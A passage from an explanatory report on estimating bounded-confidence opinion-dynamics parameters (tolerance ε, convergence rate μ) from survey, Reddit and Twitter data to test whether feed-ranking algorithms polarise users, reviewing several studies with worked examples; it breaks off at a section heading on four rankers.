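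Running the real ranker preserves those differences, but it needs inputs that the agents don't have. X's ranker uses a neural network to predict likes, replies and reports, whereas a bounded-confidence agent is a single number with no posts or history of likes. The researcher has to invent that history, along with a rule for how agents click and reply. Because the network was trained on real people's behaviour, its predictions for invented people may be poor. If the ranker keeps learning during the simulation, it adapts to the researcher's click rule, which is the least realistic component. Agents driven by language models could write posts and replies, but they have problems of their own.

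As a simpler compromise, the platform could run the old and new rankers on the same stored pool of posts, without showing the results to anyone, and record how far each selected post lies from the reader's estimated opinion. If the new ranker gave a third of its places to distant posts and the old one a seventh, the researcher could build that difference into the meeting probabilities instead of guessing a value for γ. The comparison would then reflect the actual code, but it would miss any later change in the rankers' selections as users' opinions, habits and links shifted in response.

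## Which quantities must be estimated, and from what data?

Even comparing two rankers on a stored pool of posts requires estimates of each reader's opinion and each post's position. Simulating the full loop between ranker and users requires about ten kinds of information. The platform holds most of the behavioural records. Researchers have to infer the two quantities that define a bounded-confidence model, the confidence bound ε and the convergence rate μ, from changes in opinion, because nobody has a record of either.

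| What the simulation needs | Data that could supply it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting opinions | Surveys, text of posts, links shared, accounts followed | Survey institutes; the platform; outsiders for public posts |
| Confidence bound ε and its variation between people | Repeated opinion measurements joined to exposure records; experiments | Nobody routinely; researchers have to collect them |
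| Convergence rate μ | The same | The same |
| Exposure | Log of every post shown, with time on screen | The platform; volunteers who record their own feeds |
| Engagement by opinion distance | Likes, replies and shares, plus the posts users saw and ignored | The platform; outsiders see only public reactions |
| Posting activity | Dated posts per user | The platform; outsiders for public posts |
| Following and unfollowing | Dated changes to follower lists | The platform; outsiders who take repeated snapshots |
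| Supply of content | All posts eligible for the feed, with their positions | The platform |
| Influence from outside the platform | Surveys of news use, records of major events | Survey institutes, media researchers |
| Real time per simulated step | Opinions measured on known dates, plus counts of posts read | Only a platform and a survey team working together |

The last row is easy to overlook, but it matters because opinion data alone determine only the combination of μ and the length of a step. To separate the two, an analyst also needs to know how many relevant posts people read. Suppose a survey finds that regular readers of an author close 10 per cent of the gap to that author's opinion in six months. If μ is 0.5, one successful meeting closes half the gap, so it must represent more than three years of reading. If μ is 0.01, a meeting closes 1 per cent of the gap and represents about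 two and a half weeks of reading. Both versions fit the survey equally well.

Outside influence causes a similar problem. If a scandal on television shifts many users' opinions in the same week, an analyst whose model contains only posts will attribute the change to the posts.

### Turning posts and answers into a number

Users' opinions can be estimated from the text they post. Pansanella, Morini and colleagues (2022), in *Change my Mind*, trained a neural network on posts from one pro-Trump and two anti-Trump Reddit forums. In cross-validation it assigned 82.9 per cent of posts to the correct side. They applied it to r/politics, a large forum where people of different political beliefs discuss US politics, and averaged each user's posts over a month to get a score from 0 (anti-Trump) to 1 (pro-Trump).

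A post's score is the network's confidence that the post is pro-Trump. A bounded-confidence model would treat a score of 0.7 as a moderately pro-Trump opinion, but the score means only that the wording leaves some doubt, and someone with extreme views can easily write an ambiguous post.

The scores were also unstable. Pansanella and colleagues labelled users Democrat, neutral or Republican, and only about 60 per cent of Democrats and neutrals and 70 per cent of Republicans kept their label from one month to the next. It is more likely that many users wrote too few posts for a reliable average than that so many changed their politics within a month.

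An analyst can estimate users' opinions from the links they share without having to interpret language. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) scored Twitter users who discussed topics such as abortion and gun control by the average political rating of the websites they linked to. However, someone who links to a conservative site to mock it counts as more conservative, and a website's general slant does not directly measure the user's opinion on abortion. An analyst can also estimate opinions from the accounts people follow, but this assumes that people follow accounts close to their own views, so using the estimates to study tolerance of distant views would be circular.

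Analysts can survey people directly, but they reach few users this way and can match answers to accounts only if respondents agree. Small choices in survey design also affect the answers. Starnini and colleagues note that on a scale from 1 to 10, which has no middle option, many respondents may treat 5 as the midpoint.

With all these methods, the analyst has to infer from two measurements of opinion whether somebody changed their mind. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people report the change themselves. They post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to any comment that changed their view, even partly. Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, collected about 39,800 such posts over seven years, and just under half led to a delta. The comments that earned no delta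 are also useful, because they record arguments that failed.

However, a delta doesn't show how far apart the two people's opinions were, so estimating ε from deltas also requires a separate estimate of both opinions. People who ask strangers to change their minds are also unusual. Those in the sample took part in 107 Reddit forums on average, compared with 46 for participants in a general question-and-answer forum.

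### How the choice of scale changes the forecast

Opinion, unlike length, has no unit of measurement. Two good questionnaires about the same attitude should put people in roughly the same order but may give different distances between them, and a bounded-confidence model depends on those distances.

Two people with opinion scores of 0.1 and 0.4 are 0.3 apart, as are two people at 0.6 and 0.9, so with ε at 0.35 the people in each pair can influence each other. Squaring every score keeps everyone in the same order but changes the gaps to 0.15 and 0.45, so the second pair can no longer interact. No single ε on the squared scale reproduces the original behaviour. Squaring can also make even-handed people look biased. Someone at 0.5 who accepts opinions up to 0.3 away on either side moves to 0.25 and now accepts opinions from 0.04 to 0.64, which extends 0.21 below their own score and 0.39 above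 it.

Carpentras and Quayle (2023), in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, show that real questionnaires on the same topic can give the same people different scores. They took five questions about trust in science from a survey of more than 140,000 people and built one scale from the first three questions and another from the last three. People who scored 10 on the first scale averaged about 7 on the second. When they started the Deffuant model from each country's answers, the two scales led to forecasts of average trust that differed by up to 26 per cent. For some countries, the model predicted a positive overall view of science with one scale and a negative view with the other.

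The 26 per cent discrepancy is less damaging to the model than it sounds. Meetings in the Deffuant model leave the population's average unchanged, so the whole discrepancy was already in the survey scores, and an average is a poor measure of polarisation. In a more relevant example, they invented 100,000 people whose opinions were evenly spread on one 11-point scale, then converted the scores to two other scales that kept people in the same order. The population had a single central peak on one of these scales and two peaks on the other, so a regulator using the second would see a polarised population before any ranker was applied.

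A distorted opinion scale can also make a correct model fail validation. Carpentras and Quayle simulated 1,000 people who followed the Deffuant rule exactly, and recorded their opinions before and after on a distorted scale. When they ran the same model, with the correct parameters, from the distorted "before" data, its forecast looked very different from the "after" data.

In *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error*, Carpentras and Quayle (2021) estimated how much different kinds of error change the model's results. They ran the model from accurate and from flawed starting opinions and scored the difference between the results from 0 to 1. Two runs from identical data differed by about 0.05, because the model chooses at random which agents meet. Recording opinions on a scale of four or more points added almost nothing to the difference, but a two-point scale raised it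 to 0.34. For the two science scales, they put the difference due to distortion at 0.18 and that due to random noise at 0.085, although their formula gives 0.12 for the noise level they report.

Coarse data can be good enough to start a simulation but too coarse to estimate its bound. Both runs in this test used the same known ε, so the result for coarse scales does not contradict the earlier point that whole-number answers cannot separate a bound of 2.6 from one of 2.8.

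As one remedy, Carpentras and Quayle suggest that researchers agree on a standard scale, though they admit this would be extremely difficult. Another remedy is to estimate the spacing between a scale's points during calibration. On an 11-point scale with fixed ends, this adds nine parameters, which could give a poor model enough freedom to fit well. An easier safeguard when comparing rankers would be to repeat the comparison on several plausible scales and check that the same ranker is more polarising each time.

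### Estimating tolerance from Reddit discussions

Pansanella and colleagues used their monthly scores to estimate a separate confidence bound for each user of r/politics, which they called open-mindedness. The data covered 20 months from May 2018 and about 1.09 million users. For each user and month, their algorithm works as follows:

1. List the people with whom the user exchanged replies, from the closest opinion to the most distant.
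2. Start from the user's opinion and average it with the first person's, then average the result with the second person's, and so on.
3. Find the point in this sequence that comes closest to the user's measured opinion in the next month.
4. Take the distance between the user's original opinion and the last person included as the confidence bound.

Suppose a user at 0.50 exchanges replies with people at 0.54, 0.60 and 0.80. The successive averages are 0.52, 0.56 and 0.68. If the user scores 0.57 the next month, the second average fits best and the estimated bound is 0.10. If the score is 0.63, the third fits best and the estimated bound is 0.30, so a change of 0.06 in one noisy score triples the estimate.

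Most estimated confidence bounds were below 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, with a long tail reaching almost to 1. Pansanella and colleagues point out that bounds below 0.2 lead to polarisation in the Deffuant model. That holds if everyone has such a bound, but Weisbuch and colleagues found that a small minority with higher bounds can eventually bring separate camps together. The few people in the tail could therefore affect the outcome more than the majority.

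A more basic flaw is that the published algorithm in practice always finds an influence, because it gives the possibility that nobody influenced the user an error of 1, the largest the scale allows. If a user at 0.5 has a single exchange, with someone at 0.9, and does not change opinion, the algorithm returns a bound of 0.4 even though the user ignored the distant view. It also assumes that μ is 0.5 for everyone and that people are influenced by the closest opinions first, whatever the order of the conversations.

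It also does not allow for outside events. Estimated bounds rose around the November 2018 US House elections, which might mean that users became more open to one another or that the campaign moved their opinions.

Pansanella and colleagues also report that each user's estimate was fairly stable over time. Part of their evidence is that the estimate's variance was smaller than its mean, but this is true of almost any set of numbers between 0 and 1.

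No estimate was possible for 40 to 50 per cent of users in any month, because they either had no score for the next month or had exchanged no replies. These were mostly less active users, whom a platform would still have to simulate. People who read without posting may respond to a new ranker quite differently from people who argue about politics every month.

### Why a narrow circle of contacts does not reveal ε

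Luan and colleagues tested whether people interact with a narrower range of opinions than chance would produce. They studied replies on r/politics, replies among Italian Twitter users discussing Covid vaccination, and Twitter follower networks on contentious American topics. For each user, they measured the distance between the lowest and highest opinion among the people the user replied to or followed. They then replaced each user's contacts with the same number of people drawn at random and measured again.

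In all three datasets, the real range of opinions among a user's contacts was narrower than chance would predict. The difference in the two reply networks was about 0.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.63 on Reddit and 0.59 on Twitter), conventionally a medium effect. The distance between users and their most distant contact differed less from chance, with d at 0.34 and 0.27. In the vaccination data, fewer than half of users held an opinion inside the range of the people they replied to. Many were evidently replying to a fairly narrow group on one side of them, perhaps to argue. A bounded-confidence model would put the user inside the range, as was the case for over 80 per cent of users in the follower networks.

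The ranges were often lopsided too. In the reply networks, people with extreme opinions interacted much further towards the local mainstream than towards more extreme opinions. Luan and colleagues describe this as asymmetric tolerance, but their randomised networks showed broadly the same pattern. Someone near the end of a scale has little room to interact with more extreme opinions, since most of the population is on the other side.

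None of this measures ε, because the study records whom people interact with and not who changes their mind. Imagine a user at 0.3 whose contacts all lie between 0.2 and 0.45. At least three histories could have produced that circle:

- **Selection.** The user sought out like-minded people and has never been influenced by any of them.
- **Influence.** The user and the contacts once disagreed widely and drew closer by talking, which requires a fairly large ε.
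- **The existing ranker.** The feed hides everything above 0.45, although the user would find a post at 0.7 persuasive.

A new ranker that showed posts at 0.7 would shift the user's opinion in the third history but not in the first. To tell the histories apart, the analyst would need dated opinions, a record of posts the user saw and ignored, and preferably some random variation in what the feed showed.

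Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate users' choices from algorithmic filtering, and call the result an "effective" range of engagement. They also say that the earlier analysis of the Reddit data, which two of them worked on, gave only limited support to bounded-confidence updating. Even so, they suggest that platforms could change people's attitudes without provoking rejection by showing them content near the edge of their confidence interval. This might work, but it assumes that the range of opinions among a user's contacts is also the range that can persuade them, which the study did not test.

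### Do people move towards distant opinions, ignore them or move away?

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which opinion each person sees. In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) asked 89 sociology students in the Netherlands for their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then showed each student one other person's opinion on one issue, asked again, and repeated this with other people and issues. Students moved further towards the other person the more they had disagreed, with no sign of a cut-off.

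The second experiment tested whether people move away from someone they dislike. Each of 100 students interacted with a series of anonymous partners, and in some rounds learned unflattering facts about the partner, such as that the partner had cheated them in a simple game. In those rounds, after seeing the partner's opinion, 33 per cent moved towards it, 58 per cent did not move and 9 per cent moved away. The figures were almost the same without the unflattering information. This is weak evidence about real hostility because the average student still rated the partner slightly above neutral.

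The large share who did not move matters for modelling because a smooth average can hide a population in which most people ignore a given message and a minority respond strongly. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which keeping one's opinion was also the most common response. Whether participants kept their opinion, compromised or copied the other person's depended on how confident the two people were and hardly at all on how far apart their opinions were.

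Other results disagree about how influence depends on the distance between opinions. In an online experiment reported in Mäs's *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*, opinions again shifted linearly towards the average of others' opinions. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, studied Dutch Facebook users who read short arguments about development aid or tax deals with multinationals. They found that influence weakened with distance and turned into slight repulsion when the gap exceeded about 80 per cent of the scale.

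The table compares the shifts implied by the two sets of published estimates with those from a strict bounded-confidence rule that has an invented bound of 30 points and a μ of 0.2. Positive numbers mean movement towards the other opinion.

| Initial gap (0 to 100 scale) | Strict bounded confidence | Students, first experiment | Facebook users, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
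| 60 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| 80 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 21 | −5 |

Neither set of estimates resembles a strict bound, but both are uncertain. Some of the students' apparent movement could be a statistical artefact, because a person whose first answer happens to fall unusually far from a partner's will tend to give a closer one the second time, even without influence. In the Facebook study, a model with no distance effect fitted the data as well as the one in the table. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache ran a second study with posts written by other participants, and a control group that saw no post changed its answers about as much as everyone else did.

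They nevertheless used the first study's estimates to simulate 50 agents, and found that showing the agents a wider range of opinions reduced polarisation. This finding depends on an influence that the second study did not detect.

A Twitter field experiment by Bail and colleagues provides evidence for stronger repulsion. According to *When Pull Turns to Shove* (2020), politically active users who spent a month seeing 24 tweets a day from prominent members of the opposing party tended to move away from that party's positions. Starnini and colleagues describe the effect as conservatives becoming more extreme. The results may conflict because Takács and colleagues hid who the other person was, while the Twitter users knew they were reading political opponents.

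Wording may also matter. The estimates from the first Facebook study implied that strongly right-wing respondents would move away from arguments phrased in terms of harm and fairness, however close those arguments were to their own opinions. A model that represents a post only by its position on an opinion scale cannot reproduce this effect.

Given such mixed results, it would be safer to estimate how influence changes with distance than to assume a strict bound. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) includes a suitable formula. It resembles the gradual fall-off that Borile and colleagues use, but it depends on the square of the opinion gap, and its steepness can be zero or negative. At zero, people move by the same share of the gap at any distance, much as the students did. A negative value makes influence stronger at greater distances. The strength of influence is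 never below zero, so an analyst who wants to include posts that push people's opinions further away needs to add a separate repulsion term.

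## Can tolerance and the speed of opinion change be recovered from interaction data?

After choosing a curve for how influence falls off with distance, an analyst must estimate its parameters, the confidence bound ε and the convergence rate μ. In tests on simulated people, researchers have recovered ε quite accurately from a record of who met whom and whose opinion moved. They have been less accurate with μ, and when both are unknown, quite different pairs of values can fit the same record almost equally well. These results are a best case because the simulated people follow the model exactly.

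### Two ways to fit a simulation

The traditional way to estimate the tolerance ε is to rerun the simulation with many values and see which fits the real data best. To compare a run with the data, the analyst reduces both to a few summary statistics, such as the average number of successful meetings per step. The choice of statistics is partly arbitrary and can change the estimate.

The alternative is to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record written as a formula containing ε.

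Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales (2023) compared the two methods in *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models*. They generated records from 100 agents who followed the gradual version of the model, with opinions on a 0 to 1 scale, and tried to recover an ε between 0 and 0.5. Both methods were given μ and the steepness ρ. The simulation method used 200 runs and 18 summary statistics. The errors below are medians for records of 256 meetings, and the time ratios are medians over all record lengths.

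| What the analyst could see | Error in ε, rerunning simulations | Error in ε, likelihood | Simulation time ÷ likelihood time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinions, all meetings and their outcomes | 0.084 | 0.012 | 207 |
| Opinions, but only the successful meetings | 0.096 | 0.011 | 12 |
| All meetings and outcomes, but only yes-or-no hints of opinions | 0.140 | 0.022 | 2 |

Lenti and colleagues report that using the likelihood instead of simulations gives up to 4 times the accuracy with up to 200 times less computation, although some settings, including these, show a larger gap in accuracy. The median error across all settings was 0.040 with simulations and 0.013 with the likelihood. In the strict Deffuant model, bounds of 0.26 and 0.28 lead to opposite forecasts, so an error of 0.040 is twice the difference between them, and even 0.013 is uncomfortably large.

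The case where only successful meetings are recorded resembles a platform that logs reposts but not the posts users saw and didn't repost. To account for the missing failures, Lenti and colleagues averaged over every pair of agents who might have met. This worked because their agents met uniformly at random. On a platform, the meetings depend on the ranker, so the analyst needs the exposure log. With that log, the fit doesn't require the ranker's code, because once the analyst knows what a user saw, the chance that it changed the user's opinion doesn't depend on why the ranker selected it.

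A test that adds unfollowing, reposting and unrecorded outside influence to the basic model may still have no practical alternative to repeated simulation. Starnini and colleagues note that an exact likelihood exists for models in which people simply average opinions, whereas more complex models typically need smooth approximations of their rules. *Large Population Models*, a 2025 paper on simulating very large populations, goes further, describing the likelihood of agent-based models as typically intractable.

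### Deriving the estimate of ε

The derivation starts from the gradual curve, which Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020), in *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, introduced so that they could fit a bounded-confidence model to real data. If dₖ is the distance between the two opinions at encounter k, influence succeeds with probability

pₖ = σ(ρ · (ε − dₖ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

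Let sₖ be 1 if the encounter succeeded and 0 if it failed. When the analyst knows all the distances, the likelihood is the product of pₖ over the successes and 1 − pₖ over the failures. Its logarithm is easier to handle and peaks at the same ε:

log L(ε) = Σ [sₖ · log pₖ + (1 − sₖ) · log(1 − pₖ)]

As ε increases, pₖ rises at the rate ρ · pₖ · (1 − pₖ). Putting this into the derivative cancels nearly everything:

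d log L / dε = ρ · Σ (sₖ − pₖ)

At the peak the derivative is zero, so Σ pₖ = Σ sₖ. The estimate of ε is the value at which the expected number of successes under the model, Σ pₖ, equals the observed number, Σ sₖ. Each pₖ rises with ε, so at most one value satisfies this equation.

There may be no value of the tolerance ε at which the expected number of successful encounters equals the observed number. If every encounter in the log succeeded, the expected number approaches the observed one as ε grows but never reaches it. A ranker that showed people only agreeable posts could produce such a log. The analyst would learn that ε is probably large, but not how large.

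Borile and colleagues show that the problem is mathematically the same as marking an exam under the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. The confidence bound corresponds to a student's ability, and the opinion distance corresponds to a question's difficulty. In a Rasch exam, the total mark is enough to estimate ability, whichever questions the student got right.

### Five encounters

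Suppose five encounters occur at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with ρ = 20, and three succeed. The table gives the chance of success at each distance for three candidate values of ε.

| ε | at 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.3 | at 0.4 | at 0.5 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% | 2.50 |
| 0.35 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% | 2.99 |
| 0.40 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 3.48 |

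The estimate is therefore about 0.35, whether the three closest encounters succeeded, as expected under bounded confidence, or the three most distant ones succeeded and the two closest failed. In the second case, people ignore those who nearly agree with them and follow those who disagree with them more, which is the opposite of bounded confidence. The formula gives the same tolerance for both populations because the assumption that closeness helps is already built into the curve.

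The likelihoods of the two patterns do differ. At ε = 0.35, the pattern with successes at the three smallest distances has a probability of 48 per cent, and the reversed pattern is about 160,000 times less probable. But an analyst who reports only the fitted ε would miss this difference. Under the strict model, any bound between 0.3 and 0.4 fits the first pattern perfectly, but no bound fits the reversed one.

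The estimate of ε also depends on the assumed steepness, ρ. With ρ at 5 instead of 20, the same three successes give an ε of 0.39. Borile and colleagues treat ρ as a technical by-product of smoothing the model and don't estimate it. That is reasonable in a study of estimators, but on real data ρ describes how sharply people's tolerance ends, and nobody knows its value. An analyst who estimated it along with ε would get a negative ρ for the reversed pattern, a clear sign that the model is wrong. A simpler check is to sort the encounters into bands by distance and compare the success rate in each band with the model's curve.

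Luan and colleagues ran a related check on their Reddit and Twitter networks by counting each user's contacts at different opinion distances. For roughly 75 to 87 per cent of users, the number of contacts tended to fall with distance. But it fell strictly from each distance band to the next for only 3 per cent of users in the Reddit data, 5 per cent in the Twitter data on vaccination and 9 per cent in the follower network. This test is strict, because a user with few contacts can easily break the pattern by chance, and contact counts don't measure influence. Still, the results give little reason to apply one smooth curve to every user without checking.

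In the comparison by Lenti and colleagues, the simulation method matched 18 statistics, including the average number of successes per step. When the analyst can see everything, that average contains all the information about ε, so the method presumably lost accuracy because of the 17 other statistics and the random noise in each run. A version that matched only the average might have been considerably more accurate.

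### How much data ε requires

Borile and colleagues give the variance of the tolerance estimate as 1 / (ρ² · Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)). For the five encounters, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.07, so the data are compatible with a tolerance anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. A thousand encounters with the same mix of distances would reduce the standard error to 0.005, enough to tell 0.26 from 0.28. A large platform logs that many in an instant, so sample size is not the main obstacle.

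The mix of distances matters more than the size of the log. An encounter exactly at the bound adds 0.25 to the sum in that formula, while one that is 0.2 nearer or further adds only 0.018 when ρ is 20. If the current ranker rarely shows people posts near their bound, even a huge log may give little information about where the bound is. Errors in the measured opinions add uncertainty that the formula leaves out, because it treats every distance as exact.

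The estimate of ε also has a small bias. Borile and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks as encounters accumulate, and they find the same in simulations. In runs with 1,000 agents on a −1 to 1 scale, the bias was about a hundredth of the scatter between estimates, so an analyst can ignore it.

### Why the convergence rate is harder

The convergence rate μ affects whether an encounter succeeds only indirectly, by changing how far apart the two people are after their previous encounter. If the analyst has measured opinions only at the start, this indirect effect is the only evidence about μ.

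Two people who are 0.3 apart, with ε at 0.25 and ρ at 20, have a 27 per cent chance of success in their first encounter, whatever μ is. If it succeeds and μ is 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.24 and a second success has a 55 per cent chance. If it succeeds and μ is 0.5, the gap closes and the chance is 99 per cent. A second success is therefore evidence for a high μ. If the first encounter fails, neither person moves and the analyst learns nothing about μ from it.

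Borile and colleagues tested the estimate of μ with ε known and found it about 10 to 15 per cent too high. Unlike the bias in ε, this bias persisted in longer records. The scatter was also about ten times that of ε. They suggest that the cause is a feedback loop: only successful interactions contain information about μ, and these bring opinions closer, which leads to more successes. The usual guarantee that a maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the true value does not apply either, because μ determines which opinions are possible at each step as well as how probable they are.

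By itself, this bias would have a limited effect on a comparison of rankers. If μ is 10 to 15 per cent too high, changes that should take a year take ten or eleven months in the simulation under both rankers. The uncertainty about how many weeks a simulated step represents is far larger. But Borile and colleagues ran their experiments with a true μ of 0.5, the highest value the model normally allows, and the bias may be different at the much lower rates expected of people reading posts.

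### When both are unknown

A more serious problem arises when the analyst has to estimate ε and μ together, as they would on a real platform. For the two people 0.3 apart, the probability that both encounters succeed is 27 per cent if ε is 0.25 and μ is 0.5, and also 27 per cent if ε is 0.278 and μ is 0.1. Two successes therefore fit a less tolerant pair who move fast just as well as a more tolerant pair who move slowly. The difference matters because, in the strict Deffuant model, a bound of 0.25 splits an evenly spread population in two, while a bound of 0.278 unites it.

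More encounters usually break such ties, but they can still leave the best estimate poorly determined. Borile and colleagues plotted the likelihood over all combinations of ε and μ. For one pair of true values, the plot had a single best point, slightly off the true values. For another, it had a long, nearly flat valley with several local optima, which are better than all their neighbours but not the best overall. A search program that starts in the wrong part of the valley can stop at one of these and return it as the answer. Starting the search from many places guards against that, but if the valley is nearly flat, a little noise in the data can move the overall optimum a long way.

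This happened even though the analyst knew every starting opinion, encounter and outcome, and the simulated people followed the model. No platform has data like that. In their Reddit study, Pansanella and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing μ at 0.5. This produces a single bound per user but doesn't show how much that bound depends on the choice of 0.5.

### When opinions or types of user are hidden too

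Real populations also contain different kinds of people. *Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models* (Lenti, Silvestri and De Francisci Morales, 2024) simulated up to 400 agents, mostly followers with a few leaders who are harder to influence. Each type had its own confidence bound and a second threshold beyond which an encounter drives opinions further apart. The analyst had to recover all four thresholds and identify the leaders.

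With 200 agents there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to assign the two roles, too many to try them all. Variational inference instead tunes an adjustable probability distribution until it approximates the distribution of plausible values given the data, so it produces a range of values rather than a single one. The typical error in the thresholds, on a 0 to 1 scale, was 0.036 for the most flexible version of variational inference and 0.125 for a method that reruns the simulation. A simpler version of variational inference had an error of 0.044 and took about 1/36 of the simulation method's computing time.

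None of the methods identified individual roles much better than labelling everybody a follower would have. The flexible version misclassified 6 per cent of agents, the simpler one 9 per cent and the simulation method 47 per cent. Leaders made up 1 to 20 per cent of the population, or about 7 per cent on average if each setting was equally common, so labelling everybody a follower would have been wrong about 7 per cent of the time. The leaders' thresholds were also the hardest to estimate, which is a problem because a small minority can decide the outcome.

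These tests also used synthetic data, with starting opinions, outcomes and convergence rates all known. Even so, the estimates got worse when the population reached consensus. Once everyone agrees, nobody meets a distant opinion, so the data contain no evidence of how people would react to one. This matters for testing a new ranker that broadens the feed, because it would expose users to distant opinions.

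Monti and colleagues also applied their method to real data, about 90,000 replies over ten years involving 375 frequent commenters on r/politics. They inferred the users' opinions from the forums in which they posted. Their model is again gradual, with repulsion at large distances. They fixed ρ and the two speeds of opinion change, then compared four preset combinations of thresholds. The combination with the most repulsion fitted worst by far, which they interpret as evidence that repulsion is negligible in these discussions. The two combinations that fitted best lead to opposite outcomes. In one, acceptance is high and simulated populations reach consensus, while in the other most encounters change nothing and opinions stay fragmented.

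A model can also fit a record of interactions well while getting some of the opinions behind it backwards. With r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, fixed at 1 on a −1 to 1 scale, Bernie Sanders's supporters came out at a sensible −0.89, but r/progressive came out at 0.99 and r/Conservative at −1.

### Reporting a range of fits

A release test that uses a single fitted pair of ε and μ therefore hides much of its uncertainty. A better procedure would be:

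1. Fix ε at one value, find the μ and ρ that fit best alongside it, and note the likelihood. Repeat for values of ε across the whole scale.
2. Keep every combination that fits nearly as well as the best one, including any in a separate part of the valley.
3. Run the old and the new ranker under each of these combinations, from the same starting population and with many random seeds.
4. Report the range of fitted values, and how often and by how much the new ranker comes out as more polarising.

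The first step traces a profile likelihood. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) counts a parameter as practically identifiable if its range of acceptable values on this profile has both a lower and an upper limit. It also points out that checking stability only near the best estimate can miss distant values that fit equally well. A release test needs a range with both limits, but that may not be enough, since a tolerance range of 0.20 to 0.35 includes values that lead to division and values that lead to consensus.

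A wide range of plausible values for tolerance and speed can still be harmless. Suppose forty combinations fit the data acceptably. If the new ranker leaves the population more divided than the existing one under all forty, the analyst doesn't need to know which combination is right. If it leaves the population more divided under twenty-two and less divided under eighteen, the test hasn't shown which ranker is more divisive, and an analyst who tested only the best-fitting combination would have missed this. Twenty-two out of forty shouldn't be read as a 55 per cent probability, because the count depends on how finely the analyst divided the scale.

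In that case a longer log from the same ranker may not help. The useful encounters are those close to the suspected bound, so a platform could show a small random sample of users some posts at about that distance from their own opinions and measure whether those opinions move.

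## What did a simulation calibrated to Twitter data show?

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, did much of what a pre-release test would involve. They fitted a simulated population to French political tweets, ran four rankers on it and compared the outcomes. Rankers built to maximise engagement showed users more negative posts, and some of them also sorted users into more distinct political communities. The journal version, *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?* (2024), reports the same main figures and concludes that such rankers "necessarily" polarise opinion. The evidence doesn't support "necessarily", partly because the researchers had no record of what Twitter had shown its users.

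### Opinions on a circle

The tweets come from the Politoscope, a French research project that has collected political tweets since 2016. Chavalarias and colleagues used data from autumn 2021, a few months before a presidential election, and estimated posting habits from the 110,000 most active users. People who tweet that much about politics are probably not typical Twitter users.

The researchers inferred each user's opinion from retweets. They mapped the retweet network, placing accounts close together if retweets linked them. The political camps formed a ring, and the researchers used each user's position on it as their opinion score. The scale runs from −1 to 1, but its two ends meet, so users at 0.9 and −0.9 are only 0.2 apart, and no two users are more than 1 apart. If the user at 0.9 moves halfway towards the one at −0.9, they end up at 1, rather than at 0 as they would on an ordinary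 scale.

A ring has no ends, so a user in this model can move closer to one camp or another but can't become more extreme. The 1/(2ε) rule for the number of groups is also unreliable here, because it assumes a scale with ends.

An earlier study of Politoscope data identified users' political camps from retweets with 95 per cent accuracy, and Chavalarias and colleagues found similar accuracy in their own data. These results support assigning users to camps but give little information about the exact distances between them, which the simulation also needs.

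### How a retweet changes an opinion

To find a rule for opinion change, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program generates many candidate formulas and keeps improving those that fit best. The formulas could combine arithmetic and trigonometric functions. The best one was a simple linear rule for a user i who retweets a user j:

oᵢ(t+1) = oᵢ(t) + λᵢ · [oⱼ(t) − oᵢ(t)]

(The preprint gives the bracket as oⱼ − oⱼ, which is always zero and must be a misprint.) The rule resembles the Deffuant model's, with λ in place of the convergence rate μ. But each user has their own λ, and only the person who retweets moves, so the spread of opinions can grow as well as shrink. The fit also allows a negative λ, which moves a user away from the accounts they retweet.

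In the model, a post that a user reads without retweeting has no effect on their opinion. Chavalarias and colleagues say they made this simplification because they lacked data on exposure and because they measured opinions from retweets. As a result, the model, like a strict bounded-confidence model, can't represent a post that angers readers and pushes their opinions away from its own.

The researchers then estimated how the chance of a retweet depends on the distance between the reader's opinion and the author's. Retweets alone would be misleading because Twitter's ranker had already influenced which posts people saw. They corrected for this with quotes, in which a user republishes a post with a comment, since people also quote posts they disagree with. The corrected chance fell roughly exponentially with distance and also depended on direction. Users near Emmanuel Macron, in the centre,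 were more willing to retweet posts from their right than from their left, while users near the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon showed the opposite pattern.

Some later runs used a single exponential curve with a mean distance of 0.2. The table shows what this curve implies if users always retweet a post that matches their opinion exactly. The last column uses an invented λ of 0.1.

| Opinion distance (circular −1 to 1 scale) | Chance of a retweet | Average move per post read |
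|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.0007 |

Influence weakens as opinions grow further apart but never stops, so the model is related to bounded-confidence models with a gradual fall-off. Chavalarias and colleagues present the lack of a fixed threshold as an advance on earlier work, and their data do not support a strict bound. However, the curve only describes which posts people share. The researchers assume in their model that sharing a post also changes the sharer's opinion.

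### The four rankers

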